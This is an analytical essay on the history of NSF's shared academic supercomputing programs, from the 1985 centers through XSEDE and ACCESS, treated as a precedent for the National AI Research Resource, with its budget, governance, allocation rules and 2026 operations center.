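# The NSF Supercomputer Centers as a Precedent for the National AI Research Resource

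## From five university supercomputer centers to XSEDE and ACCESS

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US program that gives researchers and students shared access to computing, data, software and training for AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of the country's basic research, started it as a pilot in January 2024, a year after a federal advisory committee, the Task Force, published a plan for it. By September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects. Supporters of NAIRR cite an older NSF program as the precedent. Since 1985 NSF has paid for supercomputers at universities and let researchers anywhere in the country use them for free. When that program began, companies and the military had most of the supercomputers, and academic AI researchers describe a similar problem now. Some of the institutions are also the same,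 including the San Diego center, which NSF founded in 1985 and chose in September 2026 to run NAIRR's daily operations.

### The shortage of the early 1980s

Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, wanted to simulate quasars, but the computers on campus were too small. About a hundred supercomputers were powerful enough, but most belonged to private companies or were busy with work for the Department of Defense, Time reported in 1985. Smarr ended up running the calculations on an American-made Cray 1 at a Max Planck institute in West Germany.

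In the United States, access to a supercomputer depended on whom you knew and whom you could persuade to sponsor you, Smarr told the Los Angeles Times for *Supercomputer Network Gives U.S. a Chance to Catch Up*. The alternative was commercial time at up to $2,000 an hour. A generous federal grant for computing came to perhaps $10,000 a year, enough for five hours at that price. Walsh (2010) points out in *Connecting Minds in a Multimedia Episteme*, a draft plan for a history of the centers, that the weapons laboratories had the machines academics most wanted but admitted only people with a security clearance, which few academics held. NSF had supplied campuses with up-to-date computers through the 1950s and 1960s, but stopped in 1972.

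In 1982 a panel under the mathematician Peter Lax, working for NSF and the Departments of Defense and Energy, concluded that American scientists faced a computing crisis. A later NSF report by Marcel Bardon and Kent Curtis estimated that a remedy would cost $100 million or more. According to *Report of the Task Force on the Future of the NSF Supercomputer Centers Program* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995), a review of the program after ten years, the reports of the time called for a "balanced program" of access to supercomputers, local computers, training, networks, software and research on algorithms. Most of NSF's later reorganizations dealt with the parts of this program other than supercomputers.

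Congress was easier to persuade than the scientists had expected. Kenneth Wilson, a Nobel laureate in physics at Cornell who led the lobbying, attributed this largely to Japan, whose companies had begun to build supercomputers as good as American ones.

### Rented hours, then five centers

NSF owned no supercomputers at first and rented time on ones that others already ran. It asked Congress for $6 million in 1983 to buy this time, and a small office under NSF's director distributed the hours to the agency's research divisions. According to Bement and colleagues, more than 5,000 hours went to over 200 projects at 80 institutions. That is about 25 hours per project, compared with the five hours that a good computing grant would have bought.

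Meanwhile, NSF had begun receiving unsolicited proposals for permanent centers. Smarr and seven colleagues sent theirs in 1983. GA Technologies, an atomic research company in La Jolla, sent another for a center in San Diego. NSF planned a competition for a single center and asked for $20 million, but Congress gave it $41.46 million for fiscal 1985. In February 1985, NSF announced that it would spend $200 million over five years on four centers, at Cornell, Illinois, Princeton and San Diego. A fifth, which Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh ran together, joined in 1986.

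Each center ran its own machines and decided who could use them. It awarded research projects allocations, which are grants of computer time rather than money. NSF was trying to fix a lack of access to supercomputers, and five separate centers were adequate for that. The centers were never purely public, though. Between 1986 and 1994, computer manufacturers gave them discounts, equipment, software support and staff worth 34% to 57% of NSF's contribution, depending on the year. Including this support and money from other sources, the centers' budgets were about twice what NSF paid under its basic agreements with them.

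### Princeton and the ETA supercomputer

A supercomputer center that depends heavily on its supplier can fail if the supplier does. The John von Neumann Center near Princeton had planned around a new supercomputer from ETA, a spinoff of the manufacturer Control Data. NSF encouraged the plan despite knowing it was risky, and Control Data dropped the ETA line in 1989.

The timing was bad, because the centers' first five years were running out. That May, NSF announced in *National Science Foundation Funding Keeps Supercomputer Centers At Leading Edge Of Technology* (1989) that it would renew the other four centers and raise their funding from an average of $10 million to as much as $14 million each. It put off its decision on Princeton until August. Princeton asked for $70 million over five years, or the same $14 million a year, and NSF refused. While Princeton fought the decision, NSF officials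 were already discussing other uses for the money, according to Anderson's *NSF Supercomputer Program Looks Beyond Princeton Recall*. The options were to expand the four remaining centers, support centers that states had set up, or start a new one around massively parallel machines, which split a calculation among thousands of processors.

The loss of ETA, the center's supplier, set off a thorough review, and NSF withdrew after the review found major concerns about the center. The closure is usually attributed to dependence on a single vendor, which is mostly right, but ETA's exit may not have been the whole cause.

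It is also hard to call the gamble foolish. Walsh claims that the academic centers kept pace with the weapons laboratories between 1985 and 1995, largely because they welcomed experimental machines. Walsh made this claim at the start of a research project, so it should carry limited weight. If it is right, Princeton was unlucky under a policy that worked elsewhere. The four remaining centers kept adopting new designs, and their move to parallel computers brought a range of new manufacturers into the program.

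### From separate centers to a shared pool

After the renewal, the four centers began to diverge, each with its own specialties, and NSF's advisers worried about fragmentation and about paying for the same equipment four times. The centers responded by forming the "MetaCenter", an agreement to share resources nationally, with joint procedures for allocating computer time. The National Center for Atmospheric Research joined as a fifth member. All the machines stayed where they were, under the same management.

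NSF made a larger change in 1997, when it replaced the centers program with the Partnerships for Advanced Computational Infrastructure. The 1995 review had advised it to hold a new competition, fund fewer top sites, and tie each of them to regional and university centers. The Illinois center, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), led one partnership, which connected researchers at dozens of institutions and companies. San Diego led the other, and Cornell and Pittsburgh lost their places. The lead sites ran the largest machines, and the partnerships organized access. NSF was trying to stretch a budget that had stopped growing as planned and to connect the top sites to the rest of the system.

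In those years, NSF also partly replaced large block grants to centers with smaller awards for particular purposes, according to NCSA's own history. This change was less visible but had longer-lasting effects, because NSF could now fund a machine at one organization and user services at another.

NSF funded TeraGrid from the early 2000s to address a problem for scientists, who still had to use the national collection of computers as a set of unrelated machines. TeraGrid linked supercomputers, storage and visualization equipment at several sites by very fast networks, so that a scientist could work across them. The sites kept their machines, and a group based at the University of Chicago coordinated the project.

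In 2008 NSF invited proposals for a successor. A team from 18 institutions under John Towns of NCSA spent three years developing its bid and won, and XSEDE, the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment, began in July 2011. XSEDE coordinated the program by taking applications, supporting users and keeping the accounts. The supercomputers belonged to resource providers, which are centers, laboratories or companies that run machines or services made available through the shared program. NSF now had a single entry point to a pool of resources that could change. If a provider retired a computer or lost its funding, the program would continue, which is roughly the protection that Princeton's users had lacked.

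A shared pool of mid-sized machines provides capacity, which is room for many users, but it may lack capability, which is the power to run one very large job. Even fifty such machines cannot run a calculation that needs all their processors at once, because ordinary jobs cannot be split among sites across the country. NSF therefore bought capability separately. In 2007 it approved a $208 million grant for Blue Waters, a single machine at Illinois that could perform more than 13 quadrillion calculations per second. Blue Waters ran from 2013 to the end of 2021 and supplied over 39 billion core-hours (a core-hour is one hour on one processor core). The distinction also matters for NAIRR, because training a large AI model is one very large job.

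By 2021 NSF wanted to replace XSEDE, the coordinating body, with five separately managed services: allocations, user support, operations, measurement, and turning new software into working tools. Its call for proposals, *Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem* (2021), offered $57.5 million in total and let each institution lead only one proposal, so no single university could lead all five services. A second call covered an office to coordinate them. NSF's stated reasons were that the services had to adapt to rapid changes in technology and demand, and that access should be fair to researchers wherever they worked.

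The resulting program, ACCESS, opened on September 1, 2022. In *ACCESS*, Boerner, Deems and colleagues (2023), who were leaders of the new teams, describe "a fundamental shift" in how the system is supplied, supported and governed. They describe four service teams and the coordination office, but not the fifth service in NSF's call. A council of the teams' leaders makes joint decisions, by consensus where possible. The people changed less than the structure. Towns, who had led XSEDE, became head of the coordination office. The new program also honored every XSEDE allocation until it expired.

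The resource providers kept ownership of their systems. NSF pays for new machines through separate competitions and expects at least 90% of each machine to be open to researchers nationally through peer review. In June 2026 the pool held 55 resources, from providers ranging from NCSA and Indiana University to CloudBank, a service for using commercial clouds. Pittsburgh is again a provider, and its Bridges-2 machine serves both ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot.

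### How a researcher gets time

In the 1980s a researcher applied to one center, and that center's board of experts in computational science judged the request. The boards reviewed the program code as well as the science. If the code ran badly, the center's specialists often helped speed it up. The centers adopted joint procedures under the MetaCenter. TeraGrid had a national committee for large requests, which XSEDE continued from 2011. XSEDE's staff decided small "startup" requests quickly and at any time of year. ACCESS still follows this pattern, with a committee for larger requests and only a brief check for small ones.

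An ACCESS applicant must be a researcher or teacher based in the United States, at the graduate student level or above. Applicants may work in any field, and a grant is helpful but not required. Company researchers may apply if they will publish the results, since ACCESS does not support proprietary work. Since 2025 every user has also needed an affiliation with a recognized organization and a matching email address, which excludes retired and self-employed people.

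The next step is to choose one of four project types. The limits below come from ACCESS's *Project Types*.

| Project type | Limit in credits | What the applicant writes | Review | Requests taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | A short overview | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Up to three pages | Expert panel | Any time |
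| Maximize | Awarded in each machine's own units | Up to ten pages | Expert panel | Every six months |

Researchers exchange credits for computing time and storage. One credit is worth about an hour on one processor core or a gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. An hour on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI work needs, takes more credits. The researcher gets up to half the limit at the start, usually within two weeks of applying. For an Explore project, half the limit is 200,000 credits, enough to run a 128-core server continuously for about nine weeks.

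To use credits, a researcher has to exchange them for time on a particular machine, and the machine's provider can approve, change or reject the exchange. Providers also set the exchange rates. Since March 2025 they have been able to adjust those rates as demand shifts, requiring fewer credits for time on an idle machine or more for time on a crowded one. A project receives the second half of its credits after a progress report and forfeits any it has not used by the end.

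Maximize projects don't use the currency. A committee of volunteer experts meets twice a year and recommends an amount for each request on its merits, without considering how much time is available. If the recommendations total considerably more than the machines can supply, a formula scales them back, cutting large allocations more than small ones and favoring projects with NSF grants. The cuts can be small. In the round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS received 91 proposals and made awards to 90 projects, which received an average of 90% of what they requested. ACCESS's *Announcements* put the total at nearly 1.6 billion CPU hours and more than 4 million GPU hours, with capacity left over.

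Plans for shared computing often use a larger unit, the node-hour, which is one hour on one server. The amount of computing in a node-hour depends on the server. In the 2023 plan for NAIRR, each server has four GPUs, so the GPU time from that round would equal a little over a million node-hours, ignoring differences between chips.

When an applicant already holds a grant that passed merit review, ACCESS assesses only whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned calculations are necessary and sufficient, and whether they will use the machine efficiently. Researchers without such a grant must also show intellectual merit, and they must normally fit their research into one project. Relying on the earlier merit review avoids reviewing the same science twice, but it also means that computer time tends to follow research money, so a field with few grants will have a harder time getting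 large allocations.

### Where ACCESS stands in late 2026

According to ACCESS's *Impact* page, 58,952 people at 2,082 institutions had an allocation at some point between September 2022 and June 2026, and a little over 4,000 researchers run jobs in a typical month. The awards that fund the program end on April 30, 2027.

NSF told the coordination office in June that it intends to fund the essential parts for one more year, to April 30, 2028, while the work passes to a "yet to be announced operator", as the meeting notes put it. The extra year addresses a complaint about the last handover, when XSEDE and ACCESS overlapped by only four months. In a discussion two days later, the office assumed that the next handover would need a longer overlap. The teams were preparing their budget requests for the transition year in July. In mid-August they were still drafting plans for it, and NSF had not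 named a successor.

A merger with NAIRR is one possibility. In June the coordination office discussed using the added time to integrate with NAIRR's planned operations center, though the office's leaders said nobody had contacted them about combining the two. On September 1 NSF gave the operations center $35 million over five years, with San Diego leading and the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026), the Texas center's director, Dan Stanzione, describes the aim as "a single, coordinated service to bring NSF resources to the research community". Taken literally, that would cover much of what ACCESS does now. The September announcements did not mention ACCESS or its successor.

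## What the 2023 plan took from the NSF programs, and what was built

Congress ordered a plan for NAIRR in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The NAIRR Task Force started in June 2021 with 12 members, four each from universities, government and private organizations. It published an interim report in May 2022 and its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023.

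The final report does not name the 1985 centers program in its text or appendices. The Task Force traced ACCESS back only to its predecessor, XSEDE. The comparison with the 1980s therefore comes from NAIRR's supporters, and the plan doesn't depend on it. Much of the plan does come from the NSF programs, mostly in their recent form, but the Task Force acknowledged only some of what it borrowed.

The Task Force members knew the history. Michael Norman had directed the San Diego center, and Dan Stanzione directs the one in Texas. Manish Parashar, who ran NSF's office for research computing, became co-chair in October 2021. Two months earlier, he had briefed the Task Force on ownership and governance with four others, including John Towns, then head of XSEDE, and Frank Würthwein, San Diego's interim director. The members also consulted Sandeep Chandra and Christine Kirkpatrick, who were on the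 San Diego staff. Still, people from the centers were a minority on the Task Force, which also included a Google Cloud executive and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

### What came from the NSF programs

XSEDE is the obvious model for the plan's basic structure. Under it, universities, laboratories and companies own the machines, and a separate Operating Entity links them, runs one portal with a single login, and handles applications. The NAIRR Task Force wanted at least 18 resource providers once the system was complete.

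The allocation rules are also close to XSEDE's. Staff at the Operating Entity would answer "startup" requests, for about $1,000 of computing or enough for one class for a semester, within two weeks. Expert panels would review larger requests every quarter. The Task Force did not credit this arrangement to anyone, but XSEDE had used the same term, "startup." Towns was among those who briefed the Task Force, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence.

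The Task Force added a second route, in which agencies would award computing credits with their research grants. This would save researchers from applying twice, once for money and once for computer time. It would also tie computer time to research money even more closely than ACCESS does. Users who needed more than their free allocation could buy extra.

The Task Force explicitly credited ACCESS in two places. It recommended that the open part of NAIRR, for research without sensitive data, draw on the practices of ACCESS and two other networks that pool computers across institutions, the Open Science Grid and the National Research Platform. It also suggested ACCESS's software for logins, accounting and file transfer as a possible base. ACCESS was less than five months old at the time, so most of the experience behind its practices and software must have come from XSEDE.

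A majority of the Task Force wanted NSF as NAIRR's administrative home because of its ties with computer scientists and its experience in funding shared national computing. But NSF would have a narrower role than it had under XSEDE. It would fund and oversee the Operating Entity through an office of eight to ten people, while several agencies would pay for the machines.

### What came from elsewhere

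The NAIRR Task Force took this division of labor from a 1999 National Research Council study of synchrotrons, neutron sources and high-magnetic-field laboratories, which are large facilities that scientists from many fields visit to run experiments. Under this model, called "cooperative stewardship", one agency builds and runs the core of a facility, and other agencies, companies and institutions help pay for the experimental stations around it. For NAIRR, a Steering Committee of senior officials from the participating agencies would set the strategy and choose the resource providers.

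The analogy is loose because a synchrotron's lead agency pays for the ring, which every experiment needs. NAIRR's lead agency would pay for the portal, the help desk and the staff, at about $60 million of a $440 million annual budget. Almost everything users came for would depend on other agencies getting their own money from Congress. In this respect the plan was more fragile than XSEDE, the program it resembled, because NSF paid for both XSEDE's coordination and its supercomputers.

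In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force had also proposed a board of governors to oversee the organization running NAIRR. It later dropped the idea because a board and a Steering Committee might give conflicting instructions.

XSEDE and ACCESS served mainly open research, so the Task Force also had to look elsewhere for ways to handle sensitive data. It proposed a secure zone where approved researchers could use material such as health records and confidential government statistics. Access would follow the Five Safes, a framework for controlling projects, people, settings, data and outputs. A specialized provider would run the zone, which the Task Force expected to open later than the rest of the resource because of the legal work.

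Ethics review was also new. NAIRR's Operating Entity would judge the science in proposals, and would also evaluate both the proposals and datasets offered by providers for their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. An ethics board would advise the Operating Entity, and users would have to take training every year.

The plan's use of commercial cloud computing was less of a departure. NSF already paid for CloudBank, and the National Institutes of Health had a similar program, STRIDES, which was the subject of the Task Force's first outside briefing. The plan added a new role for the Operating Entity, which would negotiate discounted cloud contracts for NAIRR's users so they could use the latest hardware without waiting for a university to install it.

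### The budget

The NSF programs may have influenced the plan most through its budget. To estimate the cost of a resource that did not yet exist, the NAIRR Task Force started from one agency's investments in advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. It did not name the agency, which was probably NSF. Researchers had requested far more time than the machines could supply, and the Task Force estimated that meeting that demand would have cost over $1 billion for about 19,000 users. That is about $53 million per 1,000 users over the six years, or roughly $9,000 per user per year.

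To get from there to a budget for NAIRR, the members assumed that all federally funded AI researchers in the target groups would use it to some extent, that the average researcher would need about as much computing as a typical supercomputer user, and that the field would keep growing quickly. They then added money for data, software and training, and arrived at $2.6 billion over six years. They did not publish a formula for this last step.

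The weakest part of the plan seems to be its treatment of AI researchers like existing supercomputer users. The Task Force noted that the largest AI models had grown from 175 billion parameters in 2020 to more than 1.6 trillion in 2021. Computing demand grows that fast in few sciences, so past supercomputer use was a poor guide to what AI researchers would soon want.

| Part of the plan | Cost | What it would buy |
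|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million a year | Computing, data, software and training |
| Operating Entity | $60 million a year ($70 million in the first) | Portal, user support, data curation, development and governance |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million a year | Independent reviews of NAIRR and its parts |

The plan would fund providers in rounds of $750 million every two years. Each round would fund at least six providers for up to six years, with no award above $200 million. Agencies would therefore replace about a third of the resources every two years, and no single failure could disable much of the system. The Task Force also drafted a bill that would authorize $440 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2028.

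For this money, the Task Force wanted 48 to 60 million node-hours a year at first, and 140 to 180 million by around the end of the second year. A server running nonstop provides 8,760 node-hours a year, so the initial target needs about 5,500 to 6,800 servers, or 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs if each server has four. The later target needs about 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs. The real numbers would have to be higher, since machines are sometimes idle or under repair.

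Under the later target, 150,000 researchers would each get 1,000 node-hours, equivalent to using one four-GPU server for about six weeks. The same resources could instead serve 75,000 researchers and up to 120 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which implies about 625,000 node-hours per team. The Task Force also wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters. The plan therefore covered both capability and capacity, although most of the planned hours were for ordinary users.

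The budget might not have covered all this. At $53 million per 1,000 users, the $2.25 billion for resource providers would support about 42,000 people, not 150,000. Falling prices might have closed some of the gap, but the Task Force left them out of its figures.

A later purchase provides a rough check on the plan's cost estimate. In 2024 NSF awarded San Diego $5.3 million to add 34 servers, each with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs, to its Expanse supercomputer for the NAIRR pilot. According to Bruch (2024), the award also covered storage and two years of operation. That is about $156,000 per server, and at this price the later capacity target would cost $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion. The H100 is much faster than the GPUs most universities had in 2022, so fewer of them would do the same work. The plan's cost estimate looks somewhat optimistic.

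### A pilot in place of the plan

The Task Force suggested a stopgap pilot that would use existing machines, start quickly, and wind down once the full NAIRR was working in its second year. The full version did not arrive on schedule, and the pilot took its place.

The full version of NAIRR needed legislation from Congress. In July 2023 members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act in the House and the Senate to establish NAIRR in law. It did not pass before that Congress ended, and House sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. NSF began the pilot in January 2024 without waiting for the bill, under an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous October. According to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026), the pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent.

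Companies have been central to the pilot. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners, including nonprofits. NVIDIA committed $30 million in technology over two years, partly as time on its DGX Cloud service, according to the news site Executive Gov (2024). The Task Force had expected companies to sell services to NAIRR, or to contribute them in exchange for access or other benefits. The pilot relies on donations, which makes it more like the centers of the 1980s than like the 2023 plan. But these sums are small compared with the plan's. NVIDIA's contribution is worth $15 million a year, or 4% of what the Task Force wanted to spend on resources.

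The pilot also reaches relatively few people. In its first two and a half years it connected about 900 research teams and educators, from all 50 states, according to Bruch. The Task Force's initial target was 50,000 researchers. These figures are not directly comparable, because a team or a class can include many people and NSF refers to thousands of participants, but the gap is still very large. The new servers on Expanse have 136 GPUs in total, about half a percent of the plan's initial capacity, though Expanse is only one of the pilot's machines.

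NSF maintains that the pilot has demonstrated demand for a national resource, but its announcement of the operations center does not give the number of applications or rejections, which would be the most direct evidence. The evidence for a general shortage is stronger. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a study NSF requested, describes the number of researchers who depend on shared computing and the cost of hardware as "rising rapidly, outpacing public investment".

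### The operations center

The center NSF announced in September 2026 most closely resembles the plan's Operating Entity. San Diego and Texas will coordinate the resource providers, run a national portal, train and support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the permanent program. They will build the portal on software the Texas center already has, according to Bruch.

The center's award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, compared with about $60 million a year for the Operating Entity in the plan. The Task Force had set aside $10 million a year just for the portal and for integrating resources. The award is also small by the standards of the older programs. Zverina reports in *National Science Foundation Awards $110 Million for XSEDE 2.0 Program* that XSEDE's second phase received $110 million over five years, more than three times as much. Existing software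 will save the center some money, but the center can hardly do everything in the plan on this budget.

Some of the people who shaped the plan will now carry it out. Würthwein, who briefed the Task Force in 2021, directs the new center, and Stanzione, a former Task Force member, heads its partner in Texas. This isn't very surprising, since few organizations have run anything similar. San Diego also helps manage ACCESS's coordination office under an agreement that runs to June 2027, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2022) valued at $1.25 million. If NSF merges the two programs, San Diego will already have worked on both.

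NSF's list of duties for the center does not include the plan's ethics board, and its announcement does not mention the plan's Steering Committee of agencies. The list does include gathering input from researchers, which the plan assigned to a User Committee. The Task Force's four goals were innovation, diversity of talent, capacity and trustworthy AI. The current goals still cover discovery, access to resources and trust, but replace diversity with expanding and training the AI workforce.

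### Hubs, data and other agencies

NSF has put more money into programs around the operations center than into the center. In August 2026 it announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, partnerships of state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies that will widen access to computing and train people to use it. The 2023 plan had no such regional program, and the hubs are closer to the regional ties that the 1995 review of the supercomputer centers recommended. NSF has also announced $83 million in awards for national data infrastructure, and the operations center will coordinate with both programs.

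For very large jobs, NAIRR will depend on NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas center leads and NSF funds separately. Stanzione told Bruch that the facility will supply the computing and data infrastructure that NAIRR's users need "for discovery at scale". NSF made a similar arrangement for very large jobs with Blue Waters.

The outcome differs most from the plan in the participation of other agencies. The Task Force wanted every federal agency that funds AI research to help manage and pay for NAIRR. The Department of Energy, one of the largest of these agencies, now leads its own program, the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Ashley Atkins, the operations center's deputy director, told Bruch that the center is aligned with Genesis because it gives the wider research community access to computing, data and training. That alignment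 does not commit the department to pay for any of NAIRR's resources.

The Task Force had asked Congress for $440 million a year. NSF cites neither an authorizing law nor an appropriation for NAIRR in its announcement of the operations center, so the closest comparison is with the spending it has announced. The center, the hubs, the data awards and the Expanse servers add up to about $223 million over several years, about half of what the Task Force proposed for a single year. This total leaves out donations and NSF's existing supercomputers, and it includes hubs and data systems that will also serve other purposes.

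## What reviews and usage records show about the NSF programs

Whether a smaller NAIRR is worth having depends partly on how well the older programs worked. NSF has good records of who used its supercomputers and how much, but much weaker evidence of what the computer time added to American science.

### The 1995 review

After the centers' first ten years, NSF asked a panel chaired by Edward Hayes, a vice president of Ohio State University, whether to continue, restructure or end the program. Between January and September 1995, the panel interviewed 30 people from universities, government and industry, visited every center, surveyed researchers online, and matched the centers' usage records to NSF's database of grants. The interviewees included Michael Norman, a scientist who later served on the NAIRR Task Force.

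Bement and colleagues counted 7,000 to 8,000 users a year, and about 20,000 over the decade. Mathematics and the physical sciences took 57% of the research time in fiscal 1994. About 8% of users consumed about 80% of the time. The number of users peaked in 1992 and then fell, partly because the centers were helping people with small jobs move to workstations. The panel saw no harm in this and thought the centers should concentrate on problems that needed the most powerful machines, leaving small jobs to cheaper computers. The 2023 plan for NAIRR has nearly the opposite priority, with most of its hours meant for ordinary users.

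The science was harder to judge. The panel took 1,428 large projects from fiscal 1992 to February 1995 and identified their 320 leaders, who held 1,245 NSF grants worth about $318 million, or $993,000 per leader. NSF's outside reviewers rate every proposal on a scale from excellent to poor, and the leaders' proposals averaged between excellent and very good. The panel could not distinguish these scores from those of a random sample of NSF grants. By this measure, the heaviest users were not better scientists than the average grantee, though they had more grant money.

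This was a weak test, as the panel admitted. Reviewers score a proposal before the research happens, and the panel counted all of a leader's grants, including any unrelated to supercomputers. It also looked only at funded proposals, which tend to score well, and this left little room for a difference. The result still counters one complaint of the time, that the centers' own allocation boards were letting in science below NSF's usual standard.

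Only 14 of the 50 project leaders who used the most time in fiscal 1995 had been in the top 50 in 1992, which is evidence against the suspicion, also held by some observers, that the same projects kept hold of the machines year after year. The 1995 data stop in February, about five months into the fiscal year, so part of this turnover may reflect who was running a big job that winter. Of the 513 people who answered the survey, 78% said supercomputing centers had a significant or critical influence on their research. This result is less useful because the NSF centers had helped to publicize the survey and three-quarters of the respondents had used one of them in the past year.

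The specific results are more persuasive. Researchers using the Pittsburgh and Illinois machines simulated the chemistry of smog over several days, and the panel credits their findings with a change in the Clean Air Act. Cosmologists went from modeling the universe in two dimensions to three. The panel borrowed the term "time machine" for this benefit, and estimated that in several fields the best computers put academics five to ten years ahead. This is an argument about getting results sooner, since most of these calculations would eventually have become possible on ordinary machines.

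### Whether to keep the centers

NSF closes its research centers on a schedule, but it keeps facilities such as telescopes for as long as scientists need them. The supercomputer centers had features of both. Part of the original case for them was that researchers lacked access to computing. By 1995 the panel doubted this, because universities could buy mid-sized parallel computers and academics had several other sources of computing.

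Critics also argued that free computer time distorted research. An NSF program officer could treat it as costless because another part of the budget paid for it, and a researcher might use a center when a local workstation would be cheaper. The panel found little evidence of this and noted that nearly all users already had powerful workstations. One proposed remedy was "green stamps", a currency that NSF's research divisions would give their grantees to spend at the centers. The panel liked the aims but worried that the stamps would turn into cash, which researchers might spend on their own immediate needs and never pool enough for a very large machine. ACCESS's credits closely resemble the stamps, as do the credits that agencies would have awarded with grants under the 2023 plan.

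Industry's use of the centers was also a concern, since income from selling computer time had fallen from its peak in the late 1980s. The drop in fiscal 1991 came from three companies that stopped buying time and later got their own supercomputers, which the panel thought could be considered a success. Companies were using more hours than before, but at much lower prices. Their other payments, mainly membership fees for training and early access to technology, came to $5.3 million in fiscal 1994, or 4.3% of the centers' total budgets.

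The panel compared five options. It left out a larger program because it did not expect NSF to have the money.

| Option | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Several leading centers, as before | It had worked for ten years | Too little support for mid-sized machines |
| A few leading centers, each with regional and university partners | Lower cost and wider training | Less money for the largest machines, and harder management |
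| One leading center with partners | A much more powerful main site | No competition, and one center choosing the technology for everyone |
| A center for each discipline | Closer attention to each field's needs | Small fields might lose out, with less exchange between fields |
| No centers | Researchers would control the money | Nobody would reliably pay for the largest machines |

It chose the partnerships, which NSF set up in 1997. Having fewer leading sites was mostly a matter of money. An earlier panel had assumed the budget would double in five years, but it did not. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, had helped pay for parallel machines at all four centers and was likely to cut back. The largest machines could cost $20 million to $30 million each, more than NSF could afford at four sites.

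The panel also asked ARPA, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Departments of Energy and Defense about sharing the cost. The agencies replied that their budgets were too uncertain for long-term commitments to joint centers. The 2023 plan for NAIRR depended on this kind of commitment.

### Who used XSEDE and ACCESS

The best recent usage figures are in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024), which covers 2014 to 2023. The researchers belong to the team that measures ACCESS's performance. They converted time on each machine into equivalent ACCESS credits.

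The number of people running jobs through XSEDE and ACCESS rose steadily over the decade, but the number of project leaders stayed flat. Most of the growth came from graduate students. Research groups may have become larger, or professors may have handed more of the computing to students.

Use was about as concentrated as in the 1990s. In ACCESS's first 16 months, about 10% of users consumed about 90% of the computing. Over the whole decade, universities in the most research-intensive category used 77% of the computing. This is not necessarily unfair, because these universities employ many of the people who need supercomputers. But free national access did not spread the computing evenly, and NAIRR's supporters should not expect it to do so without other help.

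Smaller users did benefit from science gateways, which are websites that run calculations on the supercomputers for people in a particular field. Gateways reported 35,185 users in the same 16 months, about three times the 11,524 people who ran jobs directly, but used only 3% of the computing. User totals therefore depend heavily on whether gateway users are counted. ACCESS reported 9,653 active users for its first year, which evidently leaves out most gateway users. The gateway count itself includes some people twice and misses the users of gateways that sent no data.

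There is less information on scientific fields. In the gateways, biology accounted for 93% of the jobs, while the physical sciences ran much bigger jobs and used 48% of the computing.

The trend most relevant to NAIRR is the growth in GPU use. GPUs' share of total computing tripled in three years, though it was still small in 2023, and the average GPU job became about three times as large over the decade. White and colleagues think AI is the likely cause. GPU jobs written in Python, the usual language for AI work, grew very quickly, while two widely used programs for simulating molecules hardly grew at all. The Python figures for GPUs come from a single machine, Pittsburgh's Bridges-2, so this evidence is suggestive at best. NSF's providers were also adding GPUs in those years, which may explain some of the growth. Still, AI researchers had probably begun to move onto NSF's general-purpose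 machines before the NAIRR pilot opened.

### Putting a price on XSEDE

Records of computer time don't measure its value, but several studies have tried to estimate XSEDE's return on investment, the value of its services relative to their cost. *Use of accounting concepts to study research* (2023) conservatively estimates that each dollar spent on XSEDE bought services worth $1.87. Its best available estimate is $3.24.

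The value comes from the price of a similar commercial service or, if there isn't one, from surveys about what the service is worth. *XSEDE Return on Investment (Proxy) Data and Analysis Methods* (Wernert, Costa and colleagues, 2021) covers July 2014 to August 2020. Its title includes the main caveat, which is that the ratio is a proxy for the return because nobody can observe the actual return.

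If XSEDE's help desk solves a problem for $50 and a company would have charged $100, the return is 2, whether the researcher goes on to make a discovery or abandons the project. A ratio above 1 is good evidence that XSEDE supplied its services cheaply, but little evidence of the science's value. The ratio may also be too high if universities would never have paid the commercial price. The researchers found that XSEDE's most valuable services were the ones nobody else sold, which are the hardest to price.

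XSEDE did not own the supercomputers, so these estimates are mainly about coordination and support. That makes them more relevant to NAIRR's new operations center than to the case for buying more GPUs.

### NSFNET and Mosaic

The two most famous results of NSF's computing programs in this period were NSFNET and a web browser. NSFNET connected universities to the supercomputer centers and later became a backbone of the Internet. Reports from the early 1980s had recommended networks, and Bement and colleagues list NSFNET alongside the supercomputer program as one of NSF's planned responses, though NSF did not plan what the public Internet became. The centers deserve some credit because they gave universities a reason to want fast connections. NAIRR can't have the same effect because its users are already online.

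Mosaic is a better example of a result that was not in any plan. Programmers at NCSA, the Illinois center, wrote it in the early 1990s to display text and pictures from the World Wide Web, using protocols from CERN, the European physics laboratory. It grew out of the centers' work on scientific visualization and tools for exchanging data. NSF had announced the program mainly as a way to supply computer time.

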